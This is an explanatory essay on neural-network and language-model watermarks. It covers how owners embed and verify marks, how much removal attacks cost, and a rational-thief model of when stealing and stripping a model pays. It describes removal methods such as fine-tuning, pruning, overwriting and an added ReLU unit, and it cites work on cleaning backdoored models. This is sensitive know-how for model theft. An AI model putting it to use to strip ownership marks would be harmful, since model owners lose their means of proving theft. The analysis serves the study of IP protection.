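# Cost-to-break and rational-attacker models applied to model watermarks

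## What a model watermark is, and what work factor and cost to break measure

A model watermark is a hidden mark in the weights or behaviour of a neural network that lets the owner recognise a copy. Developers want watermarks because a large model costs a great deal to build and almost nothing to copy. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) explains that a watermark helps the owner identify and claim a stolen copy but does not prevent the theft. Nobody has shown that a determined thief cannot remove a watermark, so researchers often ask how much removing one would cost. To answer, they borrow three ideas from computer security and its economics: work factor, cost to break and the rational attacker.

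*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was one of the company's internal models and that an employee of a business partner had leaked it. Later that year, the team behind a model called Llama3-V admitted building it from another group's open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without credit, and withdrew it. In both cases, the people who took the model had all of its weights and could alter them freely.

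### How an owner marks a network and tests for the mark

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that classifies pictures takes in pixel values, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and produces a label. To train a network, the developer supplies examples with known answers. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and a program adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The network is then judged by its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, on examples it did not train on. Fine-tuning continues training from weights that already work, usually to suit the network to a new task, and needs far less data and computing than training from scratch. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues,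 2017) gives several weeks as the time to train one very deep image network from scratch on the hardware of the day.

Large networks have more weights than their task requires, so many different settings of the weights do the task about equally well. The owner can therefore train the network towards a setting that performs the task and also carries a watermark.

Uchida and colleagues did this with a message in the weights. Their network sorted the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes, and they hid 256 bits in one of its layers. Averaging over that layer's filters gives a list of 576 numbers, w. The owner keeps a secret table X of random numbers with 256 rows and 576 columns. To read bit j of the message, the owner multiplies each number in w by the matching entry in row j and adds up the products:

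b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise.

In an unmarked network, each sum is about equally likely to fall on either side of zero, and the researchers found 53% of the bits wrong. To write the message, they added a second term to the loss function, a penalty that shrinks as the 256 sums move to their correct sides. Each bit depends on all 576 numbers, so none of them has to change much. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of the test pictures and the unmarked one 8.04%, so the mark did not noticeably reduce accuracy. When they instead wrote the message into a finished network without also training it on the task, the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was correct.

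How well the message survived depended a good deal on the attack. It came through later fine-tuning without a wrong bit, and it also survived when the researchers set 65% of the layer's weights to zero. Writing a second message over it by the same method flipped 30.9% of the bits in this layer, but only 0.4% in a larger one.

Verification, the owner's test for the mark, is white-box in this scheme, meaning the owner must inspect the weights. A thief who runs the stolen model on a private server and sells answers over the internet will not hand over the weights. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on marking language models, gives this as the main limit of white-box methods. In black-box verification, the owner only needs to send the model queries and read its replies.

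The standard black-box example comes from Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They collected 100 abstract images that belonged to none of the network's classes, gave each a random label, and trained the network on these images along with its ordinary training data. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the 100 images and counts how many receive their preset labels. A count above some high threshold suggests the model is a copy. On CIFAR-10, the marked network returned all 100 preset labels, while an unmarked network returned 7, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. Ordinary accuracy was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the unmarked network matched one label, and accuracy was 73.67% with the mark and 74.01% without.

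The owner also has to show that the images were not chosen after the fact to fit the suspect model's mistakes. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment in advance, which is a sealed record that the owner cannot alter and that reveals nothing until the owner opens it. Opening it exposes the secret images, and anyone who sees them can retrain the model on them to erase the mark, so the simple version of the test needs an honest judge.

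Owners of language models use much the same method. They fine-tune the model to give predetermined responses to secret queries and then look for exact matches. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachings* (2026) points out that odd pairs of query and response can reveal the watermark, and that ordinary changes in how a company deploys the model can prevent an exact match.

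Terminology in this area is inconsistent. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output, used to identify generated text. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) treats identifying generated text as a separate problem from showing that a suspect service runs on someone's model. The techniques overlap, since a developer can train a text watermark into a model's weights and then use it to recognise the model. Xu and colleagues sort methods by purpose, which seems sensible. They also use "model fingerprinting" to cover both model watermarks and methods that identify a model by traits it already has.

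### Why the question turns to cost

Removing a watermark means changing a copy of the model so that the owner's test no longer finds the mark but the model stays useful. Usefulness matters because, as Adi and colleagues observe, a thief could set every weight to zero, which would destroy both the mark and the model. Anyone with enough data and computing power can also train an equally accurate, unmarked model from scratch. No watermark can prevent this, so their definition of a mark that is hard to remove limits the attacker's running time, and much of the field asks only that removal cost about as much as training again.

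Existing watermarks give no reason to expect more than a limit of this kind. *SEW* (2026), which proposes a more robust black-box watermark, draws on earlier systematic tests and concludes that no existing scheme withstands every removal attack. If some attack can remove any given watermark, we can still compare watermarks by their cost to break.

### Work factor

People rated protections by the effort needed to defeat them before computers existed. Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security from physical security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that shaped much of the later teaching of the subject. They listed eight design principles of their own and added two from physical security. One of those two was work factor, which compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker.

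Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who has to type each one at a terminal, at ten seconds a try, would need about 53 days to go through them all, so the password might be adequate against that attacker. A computer that tries a million a second, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought plausible for industrial or military espionage, would finish in under half a second. The number of possible passwords is the same in both cases, so whether the protection is adequate depends on the attacker's resources.

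Saltzer and Schroeder nonetheless warned that the principle applies "only imperfectly" to computer systems. The password calculation works because the attacker must search a known number of possibilities. Many computer protections don't allow such a calculation, because a systematic attack on them may be logically impossible. The attacker must instead wait for the hardware to fail or look for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take.

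They used "work factor" for the cost of circumvention alone and compared it with the attacker's resources in a separate step. Later definitions include the comparison. The IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, which adapts a US government glossary, refers to the effort or time that an adversary "with specified expertise and resources" would need. This sense is more useful for watermarks, since an estimate of effort means little unless we know who the attacker is.

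Smith (2012), a security engineer looking back at the tutorial, found that most analysts now accept the principle despite the doubts of 1975, and that it drives the demand for longer passwords and larger encryption keys. But he saw a problem with comparing estimates for different attacks. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, yet you can infer very little about one from an estimate for the other.

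Breaking a model watermark is more like exploiting a programming mistake than guessing a password. A thief can remove the 256-bit message without guessing the secret table, by changing the weights in any way that scrambles the sums but preserves accuracy. Nobody has a list of all such changes. Researchers can time a known attack to the minute, which gives the watermark's work factor against that attack, but someone may later find an attack that takes less work.

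### Cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002), presented at the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, proposed a measure that accounts for unknown attacks, at least by definition. It defines the cost to break of a system as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. The paper was about packaged software, whose buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one.

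In that definition, "lowest" and "anyone" mean that the figure is the cost to the most efficient attacker in the world, so a laboratory that tries and fails to remove a mark has learned mainly about its own costs. "Expected" means an average over good and bad luck, including money spent on dead ends. "Discover and exploit" covers finding a method as well as using it. For a watermark, the cost to break would include the researcher's time spent finding a way to remove the mark, the computing needed to run it, and any loss in the model's quality. Most published experiments cover only the computing and the loss in quality.

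Schechter acknowledged that the measure had precedents in cryptography, where researchers had long estimated what an adversary would spend to defeat a cipher with the cheapest current equipment and the best known techniques. In his example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 may be strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary who is after money. A footnote adds the condition that the adversary cannot spread the cost of the attack over ten or more thefts, since ten thefts of $100 would recover the full $1,000. This condition may not hold for watermarks, because a removal method that works on one model may well work on others. The definition also does not include a method for finding the cost to break, for which Schechter suggested offering public rewards for successful attacks.

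### Effort, money, and money compared with gain

Discussions of watermark strength often conflate the effort of removing a mark, the cost of that effort, and the attacker's profit from removing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing a mark takes 500 hours on a graphics processor. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, the computing costs $1,000. If rents halve, it costs $500, although the effort has not changed. Now suppose two thieves each face the $1,000 bill, and one would earn $100 from the cleaned model while the other would earn $50,000. The first would lose $900 by going ahead and the second would gain $49,000, so the same mark deters only the first.

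Cryptography mostly measures security by the effort an attack takes. NIST, the US standards agency, rates a cipher's *security strength* by the number of operations needed to break it. This is reasonable when the number is so large that neither the price of computing nor the reward for success could matter. Removing a watermark takes much less work, so the price and the reward decide whether an attack is worthwhile.

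Papers on watermarks, too, tend to measure the effort of an attack without converting it to money. *ArmSSL* (2026) describes a mark for encoders, networks that turn images into numerical summaries for other programs to use. Pruning, an attack that deletes part of the network, takes about three times as long as embedding the mark on two of the image collections and about twice as long on the other. Embedding took only 4 to 8% of total training time, so the pruning attack takes between 12 and 18% of it. These are running times, whether or not the attack succeeds, and *ArmSSL* doesn't put a price on them or a value on the stolen encoder. *SEW* covers more than running time, rating attacks by the access and data they need, the training they involve and the quality they sacrifice, but it grades each as low, medium or high, so the ratings can't be subtracted from a thief's revenue to calculate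 profit.

Predicting behaviour from cost requires an assumption about the attacker. The usual one is that the attacker is rational and picks the option with the highest expected net gain, meaning the average return after all costs. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) assumes only that thieves, unlike terrorists, will not mount attacks they expect to lose money on. It compares the analyst to an economist who, watching a fisherman, would ask how hard the fish are to catch and what people will pay for them. Thieves may still misjudge a particular job or have bad luck, because the assumption concerns what they expect beforehand. The assumption excludes anyone who would strip a watermark for spite, for prestige or on a government's orders. A removal cost above the model's market value does not protect against such people unless they cannot afford it.

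## Stating the security claim: removal should cost as much as training again

A thief deciding whether an attack is worthwhile and an owner hoping to deter the thief both need to know the cost of removing the watermark, and estimating that cost requires an exact definition of removal. The usual security claim, the retraining standard, is that removal should cost at least as much as training an equally good model from scratch. If C is the cost of removal, including the value of any quality the model loses, and T is the cost of training, the standard is C ≥ T. Adi and colleagues formalized this idea in 2018. Later papers tend to state it more loosely.

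### What the definition has to rule out

Submitting a useless model and training a new one from scratch are both trivial attacks. If a definition counted either as a success, every watermark would be removable.

Requiring the attacker's model to be accurate excludes a useless model but not a retrained one, which may be as accurate as the original. Answers alone can't distinguish a retrained model from a stolen copy whose watermark has been removed. The two differ in how much work the attacker did, so the definition has to mention cost.

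### Persistency, line by line

Adi and colleagues call their version of the requirement persistency. They assume that every ordinary input has a true label and that the attacker can look up as many true labels as time allows. A model is accurate if it errs on no more than a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The definition then runs as follows:

1. Take an accurate marked model, M.
2. Suppose that an attack A, given M and access to true labels, produces another accurate model in time t.
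3. Suppose also that the new model labels at least a share 1 − ε of the secret images correctly, so that the preset wrong labels have gone.
4. Then A, run for the same time t on any other model N, must also produce an accurate model.

Steps 2 and 3 describe an attack that removes the mark and keeps the model useful. Step 4 relates the attack to training time, because "any other model" includes a network with random weights that has learned nothing. If A can make even that network accurate in time t, then A is a training method and t is long enough to train from scratch, so removing a persistent mark is no easier than training.

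Suppose the fastest known way to train a model takes T = 1,000 hours, and a removal attack takes 50. We can test the attack by running it for 50 hours on random weights. If this produces an accurate network, the attack is also a way to train twenty times faster, so T falls to 50 hours and the watermark may still meet the standard. If the network is still poor, which is far more likely, the attack depended on what the stolen model had already learned, and the watermark is not persistent. One such experiment can refute a claim of persistency, but failed attacks can't prove one because the definition covers every possible attack A.

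The wording needs two corrections. Read literally, step 4 is too strong for any watermark to satisfy. An attack could check the model it receives, train a new one from scratch if that model is accurate, and otherwise return it unchanged. This attack removes every mark and takes as long as full training, but it fails on random weights, which it never trains. The sensible reading is that *some* method must be able to produce an accurate model from any starting point in time t, and Adi and colleagues' proof from the definition requires only this.

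Step 3 has the opposite fault. In their formal scheme, the owner's test fails once more than a share ε of the secret images lose their preset labels. With 100 images and ε at 5%, an attacker has to change the labels of only six, but the definition covers only attacks that correct at least 95. An attack that changed half the labels would therefore make the test fail without falling under the definition. "Correct" also has no clear meaning for the abstract images in their experiments, which have no true label. Replacing step 3 with "the owner's test no longer finds the mark" solves both problems.

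### Limiting time or limiting knowledge

Adi and colleagues limited the attacker's running time because cryptographers normally do so, and because their scheme uses cryptographic commitments, which are secure only against attackers with limited time. They could instead have allowed unlimited computing power and restricted access to true labels, or restricted both. Because they limited only time, the attacker in their model can use as much data as there is time to look up. In practice, the amount of data an attacker holds matters. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) points out that an attacker with the whole training set could simply reproduce the model, an option that a thief with little of it lacks.

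In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) mark a language model by adding small random numbers to the scores it gives to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They assume that the attacker has the marked model but doesn't know the original. To remove the mark, the attacker has to move the weights back towards the original without knowing which direction that is. Under this assumption, they prove that removal takes a change larger than the owner's by a factor of nearly √n, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224. A change that large ruins the model's quality.

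They limit the attacker's knowledge because of the same trivial attack, in which someone who knew enough about good text could train a new model. Their definition also explicitly limits how much quality can be lost, so an attacker who exceeds that limit has not won.

### A game that anyone who can train will win

Adi and colleagues define unremovability, alongside persistency, using a standard cryptographic game. The owner trains and marks a model. The attacker receives the marked model, the owner's public commitment and access to true labels, and returns a model. The attacker wins if the returned model is about as accurate as the original and the owner's test does not detect the mark. A watermark is unremovable if every polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

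An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Cryptographers treat this as a generous definition of what is feasible, since they expect the time needed to break a good cipher to grow faster than any such power.

But Adi and colleagues define training as a polynomial-time procedure too. An attacker can therefore discard the stolen model, run the owner's training procedure and return the result, which will be accurate and almost certainly unmarked, so no watermark can survive the game if its definition is taken literally.

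Their proof avoids this by assuming that nobody can produce an accurate model in some time t, which is far shorter than training takes, and by considering only attackers who need about that long. If such an attacker could remove a persistent mark, the same attack would train a model from scratch in time t, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem therefore covers only attacks that are much faster than training. An attack that takes half the training time would also violate C ≥ T, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

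The theorem also assumes a persistent mark without showing that one exists. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) compares the formal properties of several schemes and lists this one as having no guarantee of unremovability. Adi and colleagues' evidence is experimental. They gave the attacker as many examples and passes through the data as the owner had used in training, which is a suitable budget for testing the standard, but they tested only variants of fine-tuning.

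Persistency is provably false for some tasks. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) study a buyer who wants to clean a model from an untrusted supplier, which may contain hidden behaviour of the kind that watermarks use. Because the buyer could always train a new model, the researchers count cleaning as worthwhile only if it takes far fewer resources than training. They prove that this is possible when the right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Learning such a task from scratch takes a number of examples that grows with the number of inputs. Their method needs no examples, and the number of queries it makes to the suspect model does not grow with the number of inputs. However, it cleans one answer at a time, and the cleaned answers are much less precise than the suspect model's.

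For another class of tasks, which includes shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues produce a complete clean model, sometimes more efficiently than by training one from scratch. In those cases, no mark made of preset wrong answers can be persistent. Image and language networks learn far more complicated functions, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly. But it means that an owner can't assume persistency without arguing for it on the task at hand.

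### Why the standard is a ratio

With a well-designed cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds very little to the user's work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A user can therefore encrypt a message in a fraction of a second that an attacker would have to search for longer than the age of the universe to decrypt.

If training an equally good, unmarked model costs T, making watermark removal cost more than T gains the owner nothing, because the attacker would train a new model instead. A longer hidden message makes a chance match less likely, but it doesn't raise this limit. The owner also paid roughly T to build the model, so even an ideal watermark can only make the attacker spend about as much as the owner did. If a model costs $5,000 to train, its watermark can impose a cost of at most $5,000, and if training becomes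 ten times cheaper, at most $500. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) applies the same standard to a record showing that someone really trained a model, which should take at least as much work to fake as training does.

Głuch and colleagues include a ratio of resources in their definition of a watermark. They measure each party's resources by the number of logic gates in the largest circuit it can run, which is comparable to running time on a single processor. A party with the owner's resources must be able to answer the owner's secret queries correctly, since it could have trained its own model. A party whose resources fall below a lower limit must get too many of the queries wrong, even if it has the stolen model.

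The ratios they can prove are much weaker than one to one. Their main theorem says that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against deceptive inputs, or an attack that fools every model of comparable size. If the watermark exists and learning the task takes g gates, the watermark resists attackers with fewer than roughly √g / log g gates. For g of a trillion, that is under 40,000 gates, ignoring constant factors. They prove a better ratio for a family of tasks built for the purpose. The owner of a model for one of these tasks needs about d/ε gates, where d measures the task's complexity and ε is the error rate, and the watermark resists attackers with up to d/100 gates. At an error rate of 1%, removal must therefore take more than about one ten-thousandth of the gates the owner used, again ignoring constants. Removal may take far more than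 these minimums, but the theorems don't prove that it does.

### How later papers word the claim

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers and found that only the security claim for Adi and colleagues' scheme assumed a limit on the attacker's running time. Three schemes were claimed to withstand any removal attack. The claims for the other seven didn't specify whether they covered model extraction, in which the attacker trains a new model on the stolen one's outputs. The survey's own definition of robustness doesn't limit the cost of an attack either. It defines efficiency separately, and an attack is efficient if it needs few resources compared with retraining. A watermark can therefore fail the robustness test because of an attack that costs more than training a new model.

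In *TATTOOED*, Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022) include the standard in their description of the attacker, who wins by removing the mark without "costs similar to" what the owner spent to construct the model. This wording appears to cover total cost, which can include collecting data and searching for a good design as well as the final training run. A thief who can read the design from the stolen copy wouldn't have to repeat that search, so the owner's past spending may be well above T, the price of an equally good model today. They also don't quantify "similar". Their formal definition of robustness omits cost and covers any change that leaves accuracy approximately the same, so, like the unremovability game, it is stricter than the claim they set out to defend.

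*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives two versions of the limit on an attacker's resources. The introduction says an attack should not use more resources than training from scratch, while a later passage says attackers are usually unwilling to use computing resources on a similar scale to retraining. An attack that needed 90% of the original computing would succeed under the first version and probably fail under the second. The paper also lists lost quality, access to data and knowledge of the watermark as separate parts of the attacker's budget, which is useful because an attack that needs little computing may need a lot of data. The paper's own attack needs no training, data or knowledge of the watermark and loses no accuracy, so it succeeds under both versions.

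*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) treats the cost of retraining as an assumption, not as part of the security claim. It assumes the attacker cannot afford to train an equivalent model, because doing so would cost at least as much as legitimate development and leave "no economic incentive for model theft". Whether that conclusion follows depends on what else the thief could do. The security claim then covers only quality, requiring that any successful removal make the model unusable.

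Most of these papers are vague about accuracy, too. Pagnotta and colleagues ask for approximately equal accuracy, and Yan and colleagues for no clear decrease. The accuracy loss allowed affects both sides of C ≥ T. If removal lowers accuracy by three percentage points, its cost should be compared with that of training a model three points less accurate, which may be much lower than the cost of repeating the original training. Persistency is consistent here because it applies the same ε to the cleaned model and the newly trained one.

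For an outsider to test the claim, it must specify the attacker's processor time, data and knowledge, what counts as removal, and how much accuracy the attacker can lose. An example with invented figures is that an attacker with less than 80% of the original processor hours, a tenth of the training data and no knowledge of the secret queries cannot defeat the owner's test without losing at least one point of accuracy.

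### Removal as a yes-or-no problem

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether an unmarked equivalent of a marked network exists, without considering the cost of finding it. An instance of this problem, called WMREMOVE, consists of a marked network, a region of ordinary inputs bounded by linear inequalities, a list of secret queries outside that region with their preset answers, and a size limit s. The problem is to decide whether some network with at most s nodes gives the same output as the marked one on every ordinary input but a different answer to at least one secret query.

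Wurm proves that WMREMOVE is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, provided that the new network's weights are fractions of limited length. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether there is some X such that a condition holds for every Y, where the condition is easy to check once X and Y are known. For WMREMOVE, X is the new network and Y is an ordinary input. The more familiar class NP contains the problems that need only the "there is some X" part.

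Membership in Σ₂ᴾ puts an upper limit on how hard WMREMOVE is. It doesn't show that removal is hard, because Σ₂ᴾ also contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Wurm conjectures that WMREMOVE is among the hardest problems in the class but has not proved it, and even the hardest problems can have easy instances.

A proof of the conjecture would still imply little about C. The problem includes neither the attacker's running time nor the cost of training. It also requires the new network to match the old one exactly on ordinary inputs. A real thief would accept a few extra errors, so the thief may succeed even where the answer to WMREMOVE is no. The thief may also fail where the answer is yes, because WMREMOVE requires changing only one of the network's answers, while the owner's test usually tolerates several changes. The instance also includes the secret queries,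 which a thief normally doesn't have.

Much of the difficulty comes from the size limit. For networks built from ReLU units, the answer is always yes if s allows a few more nodes than the marked network has. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. Since a secret query lies outside the ordinary region, an added unit can output zero throughout that region and a positive value at the query.

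Wurm goes too far in concluding that ownership claims based on watermarks rest on a Σ₂ᴾ assumption, because an upper bound on a problem's difficulty doesn't assure an owner that the problem is hard. Wurm more usefully observes that software for checking whether two networks agree can show that one attacker's candidate failed, but not that every candidate would. Wurm also considers it more realistic for a thief to make small changes to the stolen network's weights than to search among all small networks, but doesn't classify the complexity of the small-change version.

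## Writing down the attacker's choice

A thief who has stolen a model can remove its watermark, use the copy as it is and hope the owner never tests it, or leave the copy alone and earn money some other way. The retraining standard compares the cost of removal with the cost of training and leaves out the last two options, so an owner can't use it to determine whether theft would be profitable.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Schechter and Smith built their model of computer thieves on this idea. Their thief's expected profit from one theft is the value of the loot times the chance of getting it, minus the fine times the chance of conviction. They compare this profit with zero, not with what the thief could earn elsewhere.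 A rule for watermarks has to include those other earnings and the decision whether to remove the mark. The derivation below is original, but most of its parts come from Becker.

### The thief's options

Let V be what the thief would earn from using the model, after running costs, if nobody interfered. While the mark is in the copy, the thief has a chance p of being punished and losing F, which includes any earnings a court takes back. Removing the mark costs C and lowers the chance of punishment to r. The value of r may be above zero because removal can fail without the thief noticing, and the owner may have other evidence, such as server logs or a witness.

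A thief who already holds a copy can expect to gain:

- V − pF from using it with the mark in place
- V − C − rF from removing the mark and then using it
- B from leaving it alone and taking the best alternative

B is at least 0, since the thief can always do nothing. It is also at least V − T, since the thief can spend T to train an equally good model and earn V from it. Some thieves can't get the data or computers to do this at any price they could afford, so T is effectively infinite for them and B may be as low as 0.

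Removing the mark costs the thief less than keeping it when C + rF < pF, or equivalently when C < (p − r)F. A thief will therefore pay no more for removal than the amount by which it reduces the expected penalty. The cost of training does not affect this comparison.

The thief uses the copy in whichever way costs less, so the expected cost of using it is the smaller of pF and C + rF, written min(pF, C + rF). Before the theft, the thief also has to consider S, the cost of getting the copy, including any risk of punishment for the break-in itself. Stealing and using the model therefore yields V − S − min(pF, C + rF), and it is no better than the best alternative when

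S + min(pF, C + rF) ≥ V − B.

The left-hand side is the copy's actual cost to the thief, and the right-hand side is how much better off the thief would be with a free, riskless copy than with no copy. If the two are equal, the thief is indifferent, which counts as deterrence under the rule.

S matters only to an attacker who has not yet incurred it. It is close to zero for someone who downloads a model that another person has leaked, and for many customers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* considers an attacker who lawfully obtained the weights under a licence for personal use only and then builds a commercial service on them. Against such an attacker, the owner has to rely on min(pF, C + rF) alone.

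### How the retraining standard follows from the rule

Four assumptions turn the rule into C ≥ T:

1. The theft has already happened, so S = 0 and the rule becomes min(pF, C + rF) ≥ V − B.
2. Removal is perfect, so r = 0 and the rule becomes min(pF, C) ≥ V − B.
3. Training is the best alternative, so B = V − T and the rule becomes min(pF, C) ≥ T.
4. Punishment is certain if the mark stays, and it costs the thief at least T. Then pF ≥ T, and all that remains is C ≥ T.

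The last step doesn't require certainty, since a 50% chance of losing 2T would work as well. But the standard does need some assumption of this kind. Adi and colleagues' definition of persistency doesn't include the chance of punishment or its size. That is reasonable for a definition of how hard a mark is to remove, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the definition to argue that thieves will be deterred.

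Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLO*, state more of the assumptions than most. They propose a chain of watermarks, one for each stage of training, which shows both who owns a model and that somebody did the work of training it. They call an attack irrational if it needs at least as much computing as honest training. They also assume that sales take place in marketplaces that reject any model without a valid watermark of its own. A thief therefore can't profit from a copy that has the owner's mark or no mark, and must replace the mark, so C becomes the cost of removing the old one and embedding a new one. Rejection by the marketplace has the same effect as certain punishment, and C ≥ T follows as long as training is the best alternative.

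In their experiments, forging a proof took 1.1 to 4 times as much computing as producing an honest one, which meets the standard, though only just at the lower end. The comparison leaves out data and staff, which an honest developer usually has to pay for as well, so an attack that needs slightly more computing could still cost less money. Deng and colleagues explicitly exclude grey markets and internal theft, where the argument no longer applies because a thief can earn V without the marketplace's approval.

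The rule also applies to attackers who can't afford to train a model, the only kind that *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* considers. Their alternatives are worse, so a stolen copy is worth more to them by comparison. V − B can then be as high as V, so the watermark has to impose a larger cost. The paper requires that successfully removing the watermark leave the model unusable. This would impose the needed cost, because C includes lost quality, but it wouldn't stop a thief who leaves the watermark in place.

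### An example in millions of dollars

The following figures are invented. A thief already holds the copy, so S = 0. Using it would bring in V = 50, and training an equally good model would cost T = 20. Removal costs C = 1 and works perfectly, so r = 0. If the mark stays, the thief has a chance p = 0.3 of losing F = 30.

Using the marked copy yields 50 − 0.3 × 30 = 41 on average. Training a new model yields 50 − 20 = 30. Removing the mark before using the copy yields 50 − 1 = 49, the most of the three, so the thief removes the mark.

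Suppose the owner switches to a stronger watermark that raises C to 20, which exactly meets the retraining standard. Removal then yields 30, no more than training does, but the thief keeps the mark and still gains 41. The stronger watermark reduces the thief's gain by only 8. Most of the increase in C makes no difference, because this thief would never pay more than 9 to avoid an expected penalty of 9.

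To deter the thief, the owner also needs an expected penalty pF of at least 20. The owner could reach this by raising the chance of punishment p from 0.3 to about 0.67 while F stays at 30, or by raising the penalty F from 30 to about 67 while p stays at 0.3. Raising the expected penalty without raising C would also fail, because the thief would go back to removing the mark at a cost of 1.

Now suppose the thief has a lawful alternative worth 45, perhaps a service built on a slightly worse open model. V − B falls from 20 to 5, so C and pF need to be only 5 each. The original expected penalty of 9 is already high enough, and the owner would only have to raise C from 1 to 5.

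| Situation | Keep the mark | Remove the mark | Best alternative | Thief's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, pF = 9 | 41 | 49 | 30 | Remove |
| C = 20, pF = 9 | 41 | 30 | 30 | Keep |
| C = 1, pF = 20 | 30 | 49 | 30 | Remove |
| C = 20, pF = 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Deterred |
| C = 5, pF = 5, lawful alternative | 45 | 45 | 45 | Deterred |

The retraining standard is therefore too weak when punishment is unlikely. An owner who cannot realistically test suspect models or sue anyone gains little from a mark that is very expensive to remove. The standard is also stricter than necessary when the thief has good alternatives. In the last row of the table, it would still require a removal cost of 20, four times what is needed to deter the thief. It is also too strict when the model is worth less to the thief than it costs to train. A thief who could earn only 12 from the model would never spend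 20 on training, and C and pF of 12 each would be enough to deter them.

*REFIT* (2019), a paper on removing watermarks with limited data, argues that an attacker with enough data to train a good model is generally less motivated to risk a removal attack, and Boenisch makes the same point. Suppose that owning the data lowers the cost of training to 8 in the original example. Training then yields 42, so this attacker would rather train a model than use the marked copy, which yields 41. But removing the mark for 1 still yields 49. The attacker has less to gain from theft, as both papers suggest, but under the rule would still steal the model and remove the mark.

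### Thieves who like or dislike risk

The rule treats a 30% chance of losing 30 as equivalent to a certain loss of 9. This is right for a risk-neutral attacker, who cares only about the average outcome. Becker's formula is more general. It gives the expected utility of an offence as

pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence and U converts money into satisfaction. If satisfaction is simply proportional to money, the formula amounts to Y − pF, as in the rule.

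If U is instead the square root of money, each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the thief dislikes risk. The marked copy in the example leaves the thief with 50 if all goes well and 20 if not. The average is 41, but this thief would value the gamble the same as a certain 39.6. A thief who likes risk, with U equal to the square of money, would value it at 43.2. Both figures are well above the 30 from training, so the prediction doesn't change. It would change if a safe alternative were worth 40, because the cautious thief would prefer that to the marked copy, or 42, because the risk-loving thief would still choose the marked copy.

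Attitudes to risk also affect how an owner should raise pF. A 90% chance of losing 10 has the same average loss as a 30% chance of losing 30, but the risk-loving thief values the marked copy at only 41.1 when the penalty is small and likely. Becker noted a widespread belief that the chance of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk. Later research at least supports the belief. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economics literature and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In the rule's terms, p and B seem to matter more than F. This evidence is about crime in general, and a company with a legal department may well respond more to the size of a fine.

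However, people can respond more to p than to F without liking risk. Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, point out that offenders may also forfeit their illegal gains. Suppose the penalty of 30 consists of 20 in confiscated earnings and a fine of 10. Doubling the chance of punishment raises the expected penalty from 9 to 18, while doubling the fine raises it only to 12 because the confiscated earnings stay the same. A risk-neutral thief would therefore respond more to the change in p, as the evidence suggests offenders do.

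Timing has a similar effect. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2015) shows that offenders who discount future money can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if they dislike risk. A thief may profit from a model immediately and lose a lawsuit years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a penalty of 30 due in five years is worth about 18.6 today, which lowers the expected penalty in the example from 9 to 5.6. Every amount in the rule should therefore be stated at its present value.

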